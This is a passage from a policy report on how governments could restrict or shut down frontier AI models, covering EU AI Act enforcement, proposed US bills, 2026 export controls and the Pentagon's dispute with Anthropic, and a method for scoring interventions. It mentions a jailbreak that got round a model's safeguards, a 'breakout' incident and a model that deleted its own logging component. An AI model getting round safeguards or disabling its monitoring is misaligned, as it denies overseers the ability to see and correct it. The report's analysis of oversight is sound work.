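Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code where necessary. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Article 93 allows the Commission to order the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article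 101, the Commission can fine developers that ignore any of these demands.

The Commission doesn't have to use every step. Only an order to reduce a systemic risk expressly depends on an earlier evaluation, so the Commission could go straight to a recall, for example in an urgent case, if it thought one was necessary and appropriate. EU law would still require the recall to be proportionate, and a court could ask whether a milder step would have been enough.

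The lower steps of the process resemble responsive regulation. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a formal demand. If the developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

The sequence is less suited to an emergency. These articles contain no fast procedure for an interim order, no deadline for the Commission to act, and no end date for restrictions. The Commission's strongest measures also concern the European market, so a recall would not stop an American developer from selling the model elsewhere, using it internally or training its successor. The threat of a recall might still be powerful, because few large developers would want to lose their European customers.

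### A ban without steps

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or release any not already released. The bill would also ban superintelligence altogether, along with some systems that could help create it.

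The bill therefore starts with restrictions close to the strictest available and loosens them only when the government is ready. If the first superintelligent system could cause irreversible harm, this is the safest order, because officials would not have to recognize the danger in time. The bill also treats all companies alike, which leaves officials less room to punish one of them. However, it would stop a very large number of projects that pose no such danger.

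The condition for ending the pause is strange because it depends on the government's work, not on the risk. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department. The pause could also end too early, because the department might be fully staffed long before anyone knew how to make advanced systems safe. A vote every few months on whether to renew the pause would be a better test.

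A literal ban on modifying covered systems could also prevent safety repairs. If a released model turned out to help with cyberattacks, its developer might not be allowed to retrain it to refuse such requests. Any pause should exempt narrow repairs that officials have checked.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. It includes AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, but nobody can safely test for that by letting a system try. Officials would have to rely on signs such as how well a system does research or hacks computers. Developers would need to know in advance which signs counted, particularly because recklessly breaching some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

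### Whether the fines are large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey an order if defying it costs more than obeying. The AI Kill Switch Act's largest fine, $20 million a day, affects large and small companies very differently.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the bill's minimum | $1.4 million | About 1,460 percent |
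| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100 percent |
| $65 billion | $178 million | About 11 percent |

Suppose a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year is ordered to shut down completely. Even if turning off its computers saved half the lost revenue, obeying would cost it about $89 million a day, more than four times the fine. It also wouldn't have to pay immediately, because officials can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The developer would therefore do better financially by keeping the model running. The fine would work better for a narrow restriction, such as an order to disable one feature worth $5 million a day, although officials might find it harder to tell whether the company had complied.

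The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, about 6 percent of this developer's daily revenue. But anyone who willfully violates an order could face up to ten years in prison, a sentence that a company cannot serve on a manager's behalf. Both bills also let the Attorney General go to court, where continued defiance could lead to further penalties for contempt. The threat of prison and contempt penalties would probably do more than the fines to make a very large company obey.

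Europe's maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.95 billion, or about 98 days of fines under the AI Kill Switch Act. A percentage fine adjusts to the size of the company, but a daily fine puts more pressure on it to comply quickly. Lawmakers could combine the two by fining a company everything the model earned while it defied the order, plus an extra amount. That would remove the profit from defying the order without ruining a small company over a short delay.

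### What the First Amendment allows

Laws that require permission before speaking are among the most suspect under American law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It ruled that a censor may block a film only briefly before going to court, that the censor must prove the film is not protected by the First Amendment, and that the system must ensure a prompt judicial decision. If a court treated an AI model as speech, the FRONTIER Act's six weeks without ordinary court review would be hard to defend.

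How far a model counts as speech is uncertain. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government's export-licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when a computer runs it. A model's files seem further from speech than source code, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody reads for ideas. The model's answers are closer to speech, and users have an interest in receiving them.

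An order to stop a training run is easier to defend than an order to keep research secret. Training is a physical process that uses chips and electricity, and the government can regulate dangerous experiments even when scientists hope to publish the results. A ban on publishing a training method would target the idea itself. A federal judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Even if a court allows such a ban, it may fail once someone else knows the secret.

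A licence for large training runs would probably be easier to defend in court if it depended on measurable safety conditions and officials had to decide quickly. It would be harder to defend if officials could refuse a model because of the opinions it might express. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by requiring large developers to register without letting officials choose who may do so. The superintelligence ban would face more legal risk if courts read its restrictions on systems that help create superintelligence as covering research papers or general-purpose software tools.

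Milder measures, such as reporting requirements, can raise free-speech problems too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it found that those parts probably compelled protected speech. Requirements to report monitoring failures and test results should be easier to defend, since they concern facts about a product's safety. Lawmakers would be wise not to require opinions about a model's political or social effects in these reports.

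### The case for a shutdown power and the case against

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that the government should have a lawful procedure in place before it needs one. Lieu wants federal officials to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), and Moran describes this as keeping people in control of the technology they build. Their case is stronger than a general claim that AI is dangerous, because officials without a suitable law may stretch an old one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors put more weight on information. Representative Erin Houchin said that incidents like the July breakout "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) also argues that companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

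Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, expects officials to misuse a federal shutdown power. He has the stronger argument on some details of the AI Kill Switch Act, since a Secretary who wanted to pressure a company could do a great deal of damage before a court ruled. But this is mainly a reason to change the bill, and Congress could add a time limit, a requirement for written reasons and a quick hearing. Thierer could answer that a hostile administration would get around those safeguards too. That objection would also apply to the improvised powers officials already have, and a company is probably safer under a specific law that a judge can enforce.

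His other worry, that companies will meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, applies more to the FRONTIER Act's audits than to a shutdown power. A verifier who uses the same checklist every six months may miss a new danger, much as nuclear inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to update their methods and letting the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete, though it is hard to predict whether officials would notice in time.

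Business leaders in the Leadership Now Project have also called for the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same article describes plans to rework the FRONTIER Act, with broader incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan may advance this version without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her outline, released on 19 November, would also keep state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law does, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November.

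Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. If it does not, he will be better placed to try again, because Democrats won both chambers in November and chose him for their fourth-ranking post in the House. President Trump could still veto a new bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan opportunities but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Until Congress acts, American officials who want to stop a model will have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

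## How the US government used its powers against an AI developer in 2026

American officials used laws of this kind twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a risk to its supply chain, after the two argued over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Claude models. According to Anthropic, the department feared that users could get past the models' safeguards. Only the June order concerned a model's possible danger to the public. But the March designation led to two long court cases, which offer the best evidence so far of how American judges treat a duty to consider milder measures.

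### The export-control order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went to far fewer customers.

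Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. The June order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, but Greenberg Traurig does not name the regulation it was issued under.

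Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

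The government said less. When the order ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA. He presented the work as a way to align government agencies and strengthen American leadership in AI.

Neither account settles whether the danger was real. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down a flaw in its newest product. Officials may have had good reason to keep the details from the public, since describing the jailbreak would have helped people use it. But that would not justify withholding a detailed explanation from Anthropic, which was best placed to fix the flaw.

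### Why a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone. It left older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 running.

Even checking the people who log in would have been hard. If a million foreign nationals used the two models and a nationality check caught 99 percent of them, ten thousand would still have had access, and each could have put Anthropic in breach of the order. Many people also use a model without an account, because their employer's software sends it requests automatically. For example, a German engineer at a Texas company could have been using Fable 5 all day through her code editor without ever visiting Anthropic's website.

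Officials could fairly reply that Anthropic chose the shutdown, but a company that cannot tell which users are foreign has a strong reason to cut off all of them, because breaking export rules can bring criminal penalties.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used it and most foreign customers presumably had no wish to. The limit makes more sense as a measure against foreign spies, though a spy could borrow an American's account. Shutting the models off may have contained the danger better than following the order as written would have, because nobody could then use the jailbreak through Anthropic's service, but it also meant that every customer lost access.

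Officials could have issued a milder order requiring Anthropic to disable Fable 5's cybersecurity functions until it had fixed the flaw. That might not have worked, since a jailbreak is a way around this kind of block. Officials could also have limited both models to organizations they trusted, and they did something close to this two weeks later.

### Reopening in stages

On 26 June Anthropic said the government had let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organizations, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if the worry is that the public can defeat a model's safeguards, because choosing the users carefully is a substitute for safeguards. A list of approved organizations is also much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality.

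Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The statements CNA quoted mention no conditions. They leave open whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, officials had decided it was minor, or the company had promised something in return. Another developer facing a similar order could not learn from them how to get the order lifted.

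The export order lasted 18 days, which was too short for a court to help much. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, it waited 17 days for a temporary ruling in its favor. If it had sued on the day it received the export order and waited as long, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the order ended. Its case might also have been weaker, because the main US export-control law, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

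OpenAI complied without a public fight when the government asked it to delay the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, and give access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

His objection also applies to the staged return of Mythos 5. Early access to a leading model is valuable, so an official who decides which companies get it can reward friends and punish critics. Officials do have a safety reason to choose, because a bank or software maker with early access can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. Published criteria would keep most of that benefit. For example, officials could admit any operator of critical infrastructure that met a security standard, and an applicant they refused could then show that it had met the standard.

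OpenAI could in theory have refused, since this was a request and not an order. But a company that has watched officials shut off a rival's models may not feel free to say no. If it agrees, there may be no written finding or end date, and a court has little to review.

### The contract dispute behind the Pentagon's designation

Before their dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic could not enforce it through the software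 or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use what it buys, within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the case in a memo on 2 March 2026. He wrote that an AI model is a "black box" that could hide biases or backdoors, so the Pentagon has to trust the company that trained it. In his account, Anthropic lost that trust by insisting on limits stricter than the law and by claiming a role in approving operations. He added that the company had turned hostile in the press while private talks continued, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

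Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control. It also said AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

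At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

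On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even if unrelated to military work. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

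### Two laws with different triggers

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
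| Findings on necessity | The action is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Designation struck down on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

Congress passed the first law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would be inadequate. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

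The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision. Officials can act first if they find an urgent national-security interest, as Hegseth did. The supplier has 60 days after the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

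### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the first designation on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Most seriously, she found that the government had punished the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

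Lin relied largely on the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo gave Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. The Pentagon had raised no documented supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that an agency trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements. Lin was not persuaded, because the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. She thought officials might well make a public example of a company and then quietly sign a deal with it.

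The technical case for the designation also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before installing it. The government offered no evidence to rebut this and instead cited the risk that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

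That fear has some basis, since nobody can fully inspect a large model and a test can miss what it was not designed to find. But the government conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than other large models. It treated Anthropic differently because it did not trust the company. Lin held that stubborn bargaining and public criticism do not make a supplier a saboteur. She reasoned that the law was aimed at covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

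Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer. A short exchange could have corrected the error about Anthropic's access to installed models. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months and had shown no urgent need to skip this step. Anthropic lost one major claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

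### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The court thought Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), while a suspension would have had judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology during a conflict.

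On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the 2018 law uses the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The law did not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review (2026). Katsas accepted that the California court had good reason to find no hostile intent, but held that only the older law required such intent.

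The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly, so giving Anthropic a chance to respond afterwards was enough. On speech, it reasoned that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety and excluded the company only when it refused the "all lawful uses" term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it should cover only similarly deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked.

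National Law Review shares some of her concern. It argues that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk, because it could deny the government access. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after installation.

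The majority's comparison of the two laws is persuasive, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary". A law about dangerous AI should not depend on motive either, because a model that evades monitoring is dangerous whatever its developer intended. But a law that ignores motive needs another limit, such as a minimum level of harm. Otherwise it covers almost every supplier, and officials can choose which to target for their own reasons.

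The two courts' findings on retaliation are hard to reconcile, though they may differ partly because the courts were judging different government actions. Lin also considered the president's order to every agency and the ban on unrelated business, which a dispute over contract terms could hardly explain. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work. Anthropic's refusal may have set off the designation, while its publicity made officials want a harsher response. The majority's point about years of peaceful advocacy is fair, but it does not explain why the Pentagon's own memo counted hostile press coverage as a security risk.

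### Appeals and the designation that still applies

Anthropic's win in California left the second designation in place. A later National Law Review (2026) article on the two rulings advised contractors to treat that designation as still in force and reported no further action in the California case after Lin's permanent injunction. The government's appeal against her March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

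On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. Anthropic argued that the ruling extended a law about hostile foreign actors to nearly every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

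### How the courts applied the least-intrusive-measure rule

Both laws contain a version of the least-intrusive-measure rule, and the courts applied nearly the same words in very different ways.

The Pentagon had several milder options. It could simply have stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in May (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). According to Lawfare, it could also have told its main contractors not to use Anthropic on specific contracts or, in an extreme case, tried to ban the company from government contracts through the usual procedure, which lets a supplier defend itself.

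In California, Lin asked whether Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures. Hegseth had signed statements that none were reasonably available, but the record did not discuss any. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the required explanation. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the intelligence official named in the rules. Lin concluded that Hegseth had repeated the test's wording without applying it.

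The D.C. Circuit asked instead whether his conclusion was reasonable. It accepted that he could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic said the designation branded it a threat, which ending a contract would not have done. The majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated security reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much, and noted that Anthropic's reported value had since passed $900 billion.

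This reply is weaker than the argument about delay. A designation also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which ending one contract would not do. The company's rising value is also weak evidence, since Lin's injunction had blocked the widest bans since March.

The courts disagreed just as sharply about when skipped procedural steps can be excused. Lin would excuse an error only if it clearly made no difference, and she thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more. According to Anthropic's petition, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the D.C. majority found that notice beforehand "would not have affected" his decision. If that reasoning stands, an official can skip the hearing because he has already made up his mind and would not have listened, which is when a company most needs the protection of notice.

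Neither court required officials to try each milder measure before a more severe one, which suggests that an escalation ladder could let officials skip a step that would obviously fail. But the D.C. ruling also suggests that merely requiring a secretary to find milder measures unavailable will not restrain one who is determined to act. An AI statute could require officials to name the next mildest measure and explain why it would not contain the danger. In the jailbreak case, officials could have written a paragraph in an hour explaining why Anthropic could not just disable the cybersecurity functions, which would have given a court something to examine.

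### The two interventions as rungs on a ladder

| Part of a rung | Export-control order | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible jailbreak, by Anthropic's account | The risk that Anthropic would sabotage or manipulate models in Pentagon systems |
| Evidence shown to the company | Nothing detailed in writing, according to Anthropic | A four-page memo, which it saw only after suing |
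| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, every customer in practice | At first all agencies and all business with military contractors, later only work under government contracts |
| Duration | 18 days | No end date |
| Review | No court ruling | Two courts, with an internal reconsideration while both cases were pending |
| Way down | Partial release, then full lifting, with no conditions announced | No clear condition the company could meet |

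The export order had the better trigger, because it responded to something a model could apparently do. Officials also eased it in stages as they learned more, which is how graded restrictions should be lifted. But they gave the public no reasons, and the company says they gave it few, so outsiders would have had little chance of finding out if officials had made a mistake or acted from spite.

By contrast, two courts tested the government's claims about the designation, and one of those claims did not hold up under questioning. The public can now read the memo and the emails. But this scrutiny was slow. Lin's final ruling came six months after the social media posts, and the D.C. Circuit's came a month after that. Her early injunction limited the damage much more than either final ruling did, since Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

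The worst flaw in the designation is that it gives Anthropic no clear way to get it lifted. The government told the California court that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever rights its contract gave it, so Anthropic might not have satisfied it by accepting "all lawful uses". The Pentagon reconsidered the designation at Anthropic's request and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). A company can fix a jailbreak or submit to a new test, but proving that officials should trust it is much harder.

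The government was also inconsistent about Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials were talking with Amodei about how to work together on an earlier version of Mythos. The National Security Agency had begun deploying that version, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. In June Commerce restricted its successor. One agency can reasonably value a model that another distrusts, but no single office seems to have been responsible for deciding how dangerous Anthropic's models were and what to do about it.

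### How much two cases can establish

The two cases show that officials can restrict a frontier model without a law on AI shutdowns, and that a restriction on one group of users can make the model unavailable to everyone. A court can find a national-security action unlawful within months, although another court can uphold a closely related one a few weeks later. A government can also lift a severe restriction in under three weeks, though the long record of renewed national emergencies might have given reason to doubt this.

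The two cases are much weaker evidence of how often such interventions would happen, because both involve the same company and the same administration, and the first had soured relations before the second began. Officials might have handled a jailbreak in a friendlier company's model with a phone call. Or they might have issued the same order to any company, since OpenAI also faced limits on a new model. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but outsiders can't rule it out because the reasons for the order are secret.

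The cases also leave open the central safety question of whether intervention prevents harm. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can tell whether the June order prevented an attack, since the absence of a known attack is consistent with both a real danger averted and a false alarm. The designation doesn't help answer the question, because it addressed the risk that a supplier might fail the military. Neither intervention stopped a training run or put officials in charge of a model, so the most severe measures remain untested.

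The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. The designation is well documented because Anthropic sued, and the export order became news because customers lost a product overnight. If a developer delays a model after a call from an official, the public may never learn of it. Congress would need a confidential record of every order and informal request to learn how often officials intervene and how often they are right. The record would have to include the evidence officials had at the time and what they later learned about the danger.

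## Ranking the options: criteria, method and a worked example

Without a record of how past interventions turned out, officials have to rank their options largely by judgment. They can make that judgment easier to check by stating what they want from a measure, scoring each option, and showing how the scores lead to a choice. The scores and costs in the examples here are illustrations of how each method works and where the methods lead to different choices, not estimates of the danger of any real AI project.

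### Ten criteria

Four criteria cover effectiveness and six cover accountability. Officials can score each from 0 to 10, where 10 is always best.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Harm averted | The measure would prevent most of the harm if it took effect at once and nobody got around it |
| Speed | It takes effect within hours of the decision |
| Resistance to evasion | Neither the company nor the model can easily get around it |
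| Feasibility | Officials and the company have the staff, equipment and legal power to carry it out |
| Narrowness | It affects only the dangerous model or function |
| Evidence disclosed | The company and a reviewer see the grounds for the order |
| Independence | Somebody outside the office that wants the order has to agree to it |
| Time limit | It lapses within days unless officials justify it again |
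| Reversibility | Lifting it restores what the company and its users had |
| Resistance to abuse | An official would gain little by using it for another purpose |

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose similar tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want an intervention to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to have few downsides if the danger proves unlikely, and to avoid creating an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. They also want it to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, a test that the ten criteria leave out. A halt triggered by a company's own honest report could fail that test if its rivals kept training.

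The criteria need precise definitions, or people will count the same thing twice. For example, a slow measure prevents less harm, so the score for harm averted has to assume that the measure takes effect at once. Narrowness has to be judged by a measure's effect in practice. The export-control order of June 2026 would score poorly, because it was about foreign nationals but cut off everyone.

### Scoring five measures

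Suppose officials are dealing with the model that deleted its logging component. It is still in training, so suspending its deployment would do nothing. They could demand a fuller report, send in outside testers, cut the model's access to the internet and other tools, halt the training run, or take custody of the model and the company.

Each measure can come with or without a package of checks. With the checks, an independent panel confirms that the trigger has been met before the order takes effect, the company gets the evidence in writing, and the order lapses after a week unless officials justify it again. Where the checks change a score, an arrow points from the score without them to the score with them.

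| Criterion | Fuller report | Outside testing | Cutting access | Halt to training | State custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Speed | 7 → 5 | 5 → 3 | 9 → 7 | 9 → 7 | 4 → 2 |
| Resistance to evasion | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Feasibility | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average for effectiveness | 5.0 → 4.5 | 5.5 → 5.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 7.5 | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Narrowness | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
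| Evidence disclosed | 2 → 8 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 8 |
| Independence | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 |
| Time limit | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 8 |
| Reversibility | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Resistance to abuse | 8 → 9 | 6 → 7 | 6 → 7 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| Average for accountability | 5.0 → 8.5 | 4.0 → 7.5 | 4.5 → 8.0 | 3.0 → 6.5 | 1.5 → 5.0 |

The checks delay every measure, which lowers its effectiveness score by half a point, and they raise its accountability score by 3.5 points. In reality the effect would differ between measures. For example, a time limit would probably do less to restrain officials who had already taken over a company than officials who had asked for a report.

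### Adding up weighted scores

The simplest method is a weighted average. Officials decide how much of the total should depend on effectiveness and give the rest to accountability:

total = (effectiveness weight × effectiveness average) + (accountability weight × accountability average)

With equal weights, the checked halt gets half of 7.5 plus half of 6.5, or 7.0.

| Option | Effectiveness weight 50% | 70% | 90% |
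|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller report, unchecked | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Fuller report, checked | 6.50 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| Outside testing, unchecked | 4.75 | 5.05 | 5.35 |
| Outside testing, checked | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cutting access, unchecked | 5.75 | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Cutting access, checked | 7.25 | 6.95 | 6.65 |
| Halt, unchecked | 5.50 | 6.50 | 7.50 |
| Halt, checked | 7.00 | 7.20 | 7.40 |
| State custody, unchecked | 3.75 | 4.65 | 5.55 |
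| State custody, checked | 5.25 | 5.35 | 5.45 |

Cutting access with checks ranks first when the criteria have equal weight. A halt with checks ranks first once effectiveness gets more than 60 percent of the weight, and a halt without checks ranks first above 87.5 percent. Below 20 percent, a fuller report with checks ranks first, though it would prevent almost none of the harm.

The Government Analysis Function, a network of British government analysts, has published guidance on this kind of scoring. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests grouping criteria when there are more than about seven. It also warns that when a scale's zero is arbitrary, only the differences between totals are meaningful, so an option that scores 7.0 is not twice as good as one that scores 3.5.

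The UK Treasury's guide to comparing policy options, *The Green Book 2026*, is stricter. It recommends against simple weighting and scoring, which has no objective basis and can make a decision less transparent. It accepts swing weighting, in which people set a criterion's weight by asking how much the gap between the worst and best options matters. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety may matter most to them, but it should have little weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

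The averages in the example give every criterion in a group equal weight, which a real exercise would have to justify. If officials decided that harm averted mattered twice as much as each of the other three effectiveness criteria, it would get a weight of 40 percent and the others 20 percent each. The unchecked report's effectiveness would then fall from 5.0 to 4.2.

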